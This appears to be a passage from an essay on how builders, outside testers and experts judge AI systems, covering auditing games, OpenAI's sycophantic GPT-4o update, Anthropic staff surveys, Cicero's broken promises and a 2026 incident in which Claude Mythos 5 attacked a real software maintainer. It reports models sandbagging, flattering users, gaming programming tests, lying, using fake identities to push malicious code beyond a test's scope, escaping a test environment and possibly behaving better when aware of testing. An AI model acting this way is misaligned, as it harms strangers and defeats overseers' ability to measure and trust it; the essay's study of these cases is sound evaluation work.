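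| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Three testing methods are unavailable in an ordinary chat window. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format. In another method, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and the model finishes it. These methods did no better than ordinary chat until a helper model generated many varied prompts for them. Because a chat window doesn't offer these methods, a black-box tester may still need more access than a customer has.

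One model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent testing it rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

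Looking inside did help with some models. One was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws, and the agent found this in one of 16 attempts using chat. The agent succeeded eight times with a tool that breaks internal activity into readable features, which showed signals related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded 15 times with text completion and 15 times with prefilling, each used with the helper.

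Extra tools can hurt a tester, even one who is free to ignore them. The agent did much worse with honesty steering than with chat alone, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them. On the hardest group of models to audit, nine of the 12 added tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results depend on both the tools and the agent using them. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The internal signals pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person who knew programming might have recognised the clue. The researchers also planted each behaviour through narrow training, and such behaviours may be easier to find inside a network than ones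 that develop gradually.

### Finding a hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which human testers did badly at detecting sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify which ones sandbagged.

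In the first phase, the testers had 160 working hours. They could read the models' answers, try prompts and use probes on internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have given three correct answers. The probes correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model but also raised false alarms, and the testers had trouble deciding how much to trust the probes.

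They then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some honest models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A laboratory that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to find out whether the model was hiding its capability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before relying on test results. They caution that it may work less well on models that underperform to serve their own goals. They also had only one team of testers, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how often such testers would succeed.

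Deeper access was more useful to testers in this game than in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, probably because the models were hiding different things. A model that flatters users does so in ordinary conversation, so enough varied prompts are likely to expose it. But a model that withholds an ability may not show it until further training brings it out.

### The update that felt slightly off

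Even when testers work inside a laboratory, someone has to decide how much weight to give their impressions relative to its measurements. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well on most of the company's automated tests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

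OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over these impressions and released the update.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

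None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so its results partly reflected that the model had learned to please people. AlphaGo's engineers had a similar problem when they judged its position using the same networks that chose its moves.

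The staff who designed the training knew about the new reward but did not foresee its effect. According to OpenAI, each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The testers came closer to foreseeing the effect by talking to the model. Although they worked for the company that built it, they relied on the kind of evidence an expert user would have.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to the testers. But it gave no figures on how often they had disliked updates that turned out well. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to 90 per cent of bad updates and 30 per cent of good ones. After an objection, the chance that the update is bad is

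(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent.

That would be a good reason to delay an update and investigate, but a weak reason to abandon it.

OpenAI then changed its process along those lines. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the measurements looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes to its models.

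### Asking the staff

To judge whether its models could take over AI research, Anthropic surveys employees about whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. It relies on their impressions because its automated tests no longer help much now that recent models pass nearly all of them. These employees know the job and can use the model in their own work, so they should be unusually good judges.

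The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had 16 respondents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained the survey questions while preparing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

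The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have produced the same result as 16 who each put it at 1 per cent.

Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to clarify this in a revised report.

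The follow-up could also have biased the result. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five strongly. Anyone whose first answer was too low had no similar chance to raise it. The survey may also have encouraged low answers by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

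METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had shown how difficult this is. It still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on evidence other than the staff survey. METR's own tests supported the conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a relevant field of science.

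For its next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic questioned 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not ask them to clarify their answers this time, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

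In the published results, the follow-up seems to account for most of the apparent increase in the staff's willingness to say that a model could replace a researcher, even though Mythos Preview was the stronger model. Before the follow-up, five of 16 had given higher answers for Opus 4.6, about the same proportion as for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, mainly because of how the model performed in daily work. One official made the final judgement after talking to employees and observing their research. Anthropic admitted that for such a judgement it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and published some of the model's failures to illustrate it.

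In one case, an employee asked a model whether Anthropic's own software interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave the right answer with a doubtful explanation, then confidently reversed itself. It didn't discover that its first answer was right until the employee asked it to run a test. In another case, the model reran identical code about 160 times to try to get a fast speed measurement by chance.

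The employees reported that the model was poor at managing vague week-long tasks, checking its work and judging which research was worthwhile. These abilities all matter for strategic depth, but short tests measure them badly, so someone who had seen only the model's test scores would probably have missed these weaknesses. However, Anthropic chose the examples, so outsiders can't tell from them how often the model failed.

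Anthropic has since reached similar conclusions about newer models. In July 2026, it described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and it later put Claude Mythos 5.1 "well below" the staff's capability.

### Who decides what testers see

METR could find the flaws in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic gave it the questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and answers to METR's own questions. All of this was outside-the-box access, which METR could use without seeing the model's weights.

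In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let Anthropic review its report before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, though it removed nothing, or veto the whole report. METR could say publicly at any time that it was doing the review, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR hopes to limit companies to removing sensitive information in future.

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

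The researchers disagree. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Korbak said that OpenAI dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

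OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee's job may include talking to evaluators while company policy still forbids sharing certain details. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees become more cautious with evaluators, METR could learn less even if its formal access stays the same.

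The US government has encouraged outside testing but has not required it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

In December, the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls in place, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

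Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments also set no minimum level of access, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who can use only a chat window.

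## Can builders or users tell whether a system has goals?

An auditor who knows a model's capabilities may still not know its goals. Builders and users often disagree about these goals, partly because they mean different things when they say a machine "wants" or "thinks" something.

### The early queen

Dennett gave another chess example in his book *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake, because the opponent can gain time by attacking it with lesser pieces and forcing it to retreat. The remark was useful, since anyone who believed it could plan to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program stated that the queen should come out early.

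A habit like this could easily arise by accident. Suppose a program's evaluation function adds a small bonus for every square that a piece attacks. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares and a knight only eight, so the program gains most by bringing out its queen. The programmer who wrote this rule may never have thought about when the queen should move, but an opponent might notice the habit within a few games. Like such an opponent, the designer in Dennett's story was judging a program he had not built.

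Dennett argued that such a description can be true even if it matches no particular item inside the program, because it picks out a real pattern in the play. Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that ascribing beliefs and desires to a machine in this way does not commit us to any claim about how its program works. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally arrives at the same actions by a different method. Ascribing Mary's beliefs to the robots predicts both robots' actions equally well. However, Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, so an attentive observer might be able to tell the robots apart.

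Bennett (1993) argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that Dennett ascribes beliefs too freely, since he is willing to ascribe them even to a thermostat. Bennett would ascribe beliefs and wants only where doing so groups together episodes that a mechanical explanation leaves unconnected. If all a sea animal does is wave its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical explains its behaviour, and there is no reason to add that the animal wants food. But if it gets food in many ways, after many different signals, and these have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food, the goal explains something that the separate triggers do not.

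The queen example is a borderline case by this standard. If a bonus for attacked squares accounts for all the early queen moves, the programmer already has a single explanation, and the "belief" is useful shorthand for people who haven't seen the code. The goal of checkmate meets the standard better, because a strong program gives mate with different pieces on different squares, and no short list of triggers covers every case.

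### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't show intelligence. He imagined programmers who store in a machine every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. After each later message, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Shannon's dictionary of chess positions uses the same idea.

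One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge could sensibly type any of 1,000 messages at each turn, there would be 10^90 possible series of 30 messages, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a long enough conversation can be good evidence of intelligence, because no machine of realistic size could pass by looking up its answers. Block argued against this kind of objection that the machine only has to be possible in principle, since he was asking what intelligence is.

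Both points seem right. An expert user of a real system can rule out a complete lookup table, but not a partial one that covers the questions people usually ask.

Another objection is that Block's reasoning would make every program's intelligence belong to its programmers. He answered that his machine's programmers had thought of each reply themselves, while a program that works out replies nobody had considered has an ability of its own.

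### Can a move be deep if the reasons are different?

Chess programmers have built something close to Block's machine. They worked backwards from every possible checkmate to make endgame tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force mate, but only after 549 moves. A program with the table can play each of these moves correctly without looking ahead.

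The moves in the table are extremely deep, because they depend on very distant consequences. If someone moves one piece so that a different plan wins, the table gives a different move for the new position. But all the calculation took place when the programmers made the table. An expert who called the moves deep would be right, and would be wrong only if they concluded that the program was planning during the game.

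Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in 1996 had some depth because it depended on winning the pawn back later, but it did not show the positional judgement that Kasparov at first saw in it.

In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett wrote that there was no evidence yet that Kasparov found his moves very differently from Deep Blue. He pointed out that Kasparov did not know how his own brain found good moves, and that calling the process "insight" or "intuition" only admits this ignorance. But the positions that left Deep Blue without a plan in Philadelphia gave Kasparov no such trouble. This is some evidence of a difference, because two players who found their moves in the same way would probably have struggled in the same positions.

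### Wiener and Samuel

A builder and an outsider argued about machine goals in the journal *Science* in 1960. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written a checkers program that improved with practice and could beat him after eight or ten hours of play. The mathematician Norbert Wiener cited this program as an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

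Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but he worried that a machine might act too fast for them to understand its mistakes before the damage was done. He therefore warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

Samuel published his answer, subtitled *A Refutation*, a few months later. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel agreed that future programs might modify their own rules, but only if someone had first specified how.

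Samuel was right that his program's goal came from him, since he had chosen the game, the objective and the method of learning. But knowing this did not enable him to foresee the program's moves, or he would not have lost to it. Wiener's claim was about prediction and control, so Samuel's point about the origin of the goals does not refute it.

Later systems made Samuel's position harder to defend. KataGo's developer chose its goal and training method, but he did not intend it to misjudge surrounded rings. This error arguably followed from rules he wrote, but writing them had not made him a reliable judge of what the program would do.

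### ELIZA and LaMDA

Some users have credited a system with far more than it had. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what a person typed, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If someone wrote about their mother, it might return a request to hear more about their family. It returned a prompt to go on when it found no keyword.

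Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He was startled that such short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

ELIZA would have easily failed Bennett's condition, since a short list of keywords explained its replies. A user could have discovered this without seeing the code, for instance by typing nonsense around the word "mother". But someone having a sincere conversation had no reason to try that. ELIZA also played a therapist, and because therapists normally ask questions and volunteer little, the role hid the program's lack of knowledge.

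In June 2022, Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that Google's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient. Its replies to him had described a deep fear of being turned off. Google said that its experts had reviewed the claim and that the evidence did not support it. The company put Lemoine on leave and dismissed him the following month.

Lemoine was a Google engineer who had been testing whether LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He worked for the builder, but he judged the system as a user would, by talking to it. He told the newspaper that he knew a person when he talked to one, whether it had a brain or a billion lines of code. He should have been cautious, because people had felt the same about ELIZA, a program that only rearranged their words.

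The reporter, Nitasha Tiku, then asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person. It said no and described itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had behaved like the robot it thought she wanted.

That explanation weakens Lemoine's own case, because if LaMDA adapted its account of itself to the person asking, it may have done so with him too. OpenAI's chess-playing model showed the same tendency when it answered a joke opening with one of its own. LaMDA's answers therefore gave little evidence about whether it had any fear. They don't prove that it had none, since a system with feelings might also say what people want to hear.

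### Measuring goal-directedness

One way to make such judgements more disciplined is to calculate how much an observer's predictions of a system improve when the observer assumes it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a measure of this kind. For a single choice, it works as follows.

First, choose a possible goal and give each option a a number U(a) for how well it serves that goal. Then predict the system's choices by assuming that it favours better options but is otherwise as random as possible. This gives option a the probability

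p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b)),

where the sum covers all the options. The number β represents how strongly the system favours the goal. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. Choose the β that best fits the observed choices. Finally, compare the prediction with a guess that treats all n options as equally likely. The score is the average of

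log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)

over the choices that the system actually makes. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits.

Suppose a program faces many positions with four legal moves, only one of which wins. It plays the winning move 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Set U to 1 for the winning move and 0 for the rest. The best fit is β = ln 7 ≈ 1.95, which gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is

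0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.64 bits.

A program that always won would score 2 bits, and one that moved at random would score 0.

The same calculation can compare two possible goals. Suppose the 70 per cent move is an early queen move and the best move is a quiet one, played 10 per cent of the time. The assumption that the program wants to bring its queen out scores 0.64 bits, while the assumption that it favours the best move does no better than guessing. The calculation thus measures how well the designer's remark about the queen predicts the program's moves, without anyone having to look at the code.

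The score depends on how hard the problem is. If two of the four moves win, a program that always wins scores only 1 bit, because random play would win half the time. An expert testing whether a system is pursuing a goal should therefore study situations in which few actions would achieve that goal.

A perfect table and a perfect calculator get the same score, so Block's objection applies to this measure too. The measure shows how well a goal predicts behaviour, but not whether anything inside the system represents that goal. It also covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end. The goals "get the coin" and "reach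 the end" had predicted its behaviour equally well during training.

The program's builders could not have inferred its goal from the reward they had chosen, and a user could not have done so from watching the original levels. Both needed a test in which the two goals called for different actions. Builders can usually create such tests more easily than users, but they first have to think of the second goal.

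### Was Cicero honest?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at once, and they can break their promises. Meta presented its Diplomacy program, Cicero, in *Science* in November 2022. Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against people, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

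Cicero's planning system chose its moves and predicted other players' moves, and its language model wrote messages based on those plans. Meta's researchers trained the language model to make its messages match the intended moves. They described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to, and one researcher said Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024), using game records Meta had published. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed it was safe, Cicero told Germany they could go ahead with the attack. On another occasion, Cicero was down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

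Meta's claim and these records are partly about different things, because Cicero could send a message that matched its current plan, then find a better plan and break its word. An opponent would see a betrayal whether or not Cicero had planned it from the start. Someone with the planning logs could check whether Cicero already intended to attack when it made the promise. The French case looks like a lie because the arrangement with Germany came first, but that arrangement is also only a message. The planned moves would be better evidence. The excuse about a girlfriend is easier to judge because it was false whatever Cicero planned. The language model had learned from human players, who could truthfully mention a girlfriend.

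Cicero's builders described what they designed it to do, and they seem to have assumed it behaved that way. Their method tied its messages to its plans but did not make it keep to a plan once a better one appeared. Diplomacy players would have known to ask whether it kept to its plans, since the game is largely about when to break agreements.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave experienced players a more direct role. They ran 24 games between people and Cicero, with over 200 hours of human play, and translated messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so its success came mainly from strategy.

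These results need not contradict Park and colleagues, because a program can break promises without being good at deceiving anyone. They do count against the idea that Cicero wins by manipulating people over many turns. A user who lost to it after a broken promise could easily have believed that.

### The July 2026 test

In Cicero's case, outsiders had to correct a builder's account. After a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the outside tester (the UK AI Security Institute) and the builder (Anthropic) each investigated the same behaviour by Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people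 and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious run, after the permitted methods failed, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer found problems in the code, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

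During the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, its lies were moves in a game, like Cicero's; otherwise, it was knowingly attacking strangers. In August, the institute could not yet tell when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

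*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then looked for situations in which these explanations predict different behaviour. On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

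After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody was real, the attacks should have become rarer as the evidence accumulated. They did not, so the goal of completing the task predicts its behaviour much better than its stated concern about harm does. An explicit ban had far more effect than any amount of information about the victim. With the ban, the model stopped in 22 of 25 samples. A rough version of MacDermott's calculation, with stopping and continuing as the only options, gives the goal of obeying the ban a score of about 0.47 bits out of 1. The model therefore seems to have pursued its task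 within limits, but avoiding harm to strangers was not reliably one of them.

Bennett's condition supports ascribing a goal here too. The model submitted code, wrote emails and created false identities, and in other runs it guessed passwords and tried to mislead AI code reviewers. These actions have little in common except that each might have helped it get the data.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

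Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why the model said the maintainer was simulated. In one case, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file did not favour either explanation.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the motive was probably to complete the task.

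Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports the institute's acknowledgment that the evidence does not show whether the bad reasoning caused the attack or only justified a course the model was already following. Even the model's full written reasoning, which the institute had, can't settle the question. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence, although it varied with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three of the seven models they compared.

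They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
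| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected an attack to fail, so it might attack in an easier scenario. Anyone who judged the models only by their actions would have missed this. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

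### Where the two accounts differ

The institute and Anthropic agree on the main facts, but they shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. Tech Times UK reports that in Anthropic's replays, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5 per cent when researchers added evidence that the targets were real. Both organisations found that the model behaved worse than the others they compared, and that newer Claude models behaved much better.

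Anthropic and the UK AISI emphasise different faults. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", a criticism of how it treated the maintainer. The institute concentrated on the mismatch between the model's reasoning, answers and actions. These descriptions are compatible, since a model can deceive other people while giving bad reasons for thinking they aren't real.

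The accounts differ more clearly on why newer models did better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. The institute could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Either explanation would account for good test results, but only better training would make the models safer when they believe nobody is testing them.

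Anthropic had information that might have warned the institute before July. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Studies of the model's internal activity indicated that it knew at the time that these actions were transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show that the model knew the maintainer was real, because a model can also know that it is breaking the rules of an exercise.

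In the same assessment, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's rating covered many kinds of behaviour and the institute tested one. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room to continue, which may have lowered its rate. Still, a tester who relied on the overall rating would have badly underestimated the risk of this attack.

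Anthropic is better placed than the institute to find out why the newer models improved, because it knows how their training changed. The institute says it lacks this information. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words, so the institute's counts of such awareness, which rely on the models' written reasoning, may be too low. Anthropic could look for that awareness in the models' internal activity, suppress it and run the same scenarios again. If the newer models still refused to attack, better training would be the more likely explanation.

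## Why do builders and experts go wrong, and how can their evidence be combined?

Anthropic's overall rating of Mythos 5 gave little warning of the attacks that the UK AI Security Institute later recorded. Go professionals gave AlphaGo almost no chance against Lee Sedol. Both groups made these errors despite knowing their subjects well. Psychologists have studied when experienced people judge well and when they only feel that they do, and their findings fit many of these cases.

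### Conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition serves them well, such as commanders of firefighting crews. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they describe how they set out to discuss their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed.

Both regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation prompts the expert to recall the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions, and some detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. A trader guessing share prices can't meet the first, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.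 Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible value, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

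Expertise in one task can also fail to carry over to a related one. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Chess is one of Kahneman and Klein's standard examples of a regular environment, so a grandmaster's feeling about a position deserves trust, but predicting what a particular machine will do in that position is a different skill. When Kasparov resigned the second game in New York, he had played eight match games against Deep Blue, only two of them against the rebuilt version.

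Builders get far more feedback, but it can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for situations where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. KataGo's self-play had a similar fault, since its games repeatedly seemed to confirm that surrounded rings of stones were safe.

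### Backgammon players and TD-Gammon

Backgammon experts of the early 1990s were better placed to judge a new kind of program. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned the game by playing itself. It estimated how many points each position was worth and chose the move that led to the highest estimate. After each move it adjusted its earlier estimates towards the new one, so if a position rated at 0.2 points led to one rated at 0.3, the first rating rose a little.

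The scores against people were encouraging but weak evidence. In 1991, the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. In backgammon, players can double the stakes, and a win before the opponent has removed any pieces counts twice. One such win at doubled stakes is worth four points, so a different result in one game could easily have turned the one-point loss into a win.

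Experts learned more from the quality of the moves. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece alone on a valuable point where the opponent may hit it and send it back. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost pieces higher. In 1992, Robertie published an article on the program with a rollout of both moves. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. Splitting had the better average. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and within about three years slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

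Rollouts gave experts feedback that ordinary play could not. Suppose one move is better than another by a tenth of a point, and results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points (a rough assumption). For the difference to reach twice its standard error, a player would have to try each move n times, where

2 × 1.3 × √(2/n) = 0.1, so n ≈ 1,350.

No player reaches the same complicated position very often. In the final of a 1988 backgammon tournament, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made a move that three world-class commentators approved. In a later rollout, TD-Gammon's choice scored nearly a tenth of a point better than his.

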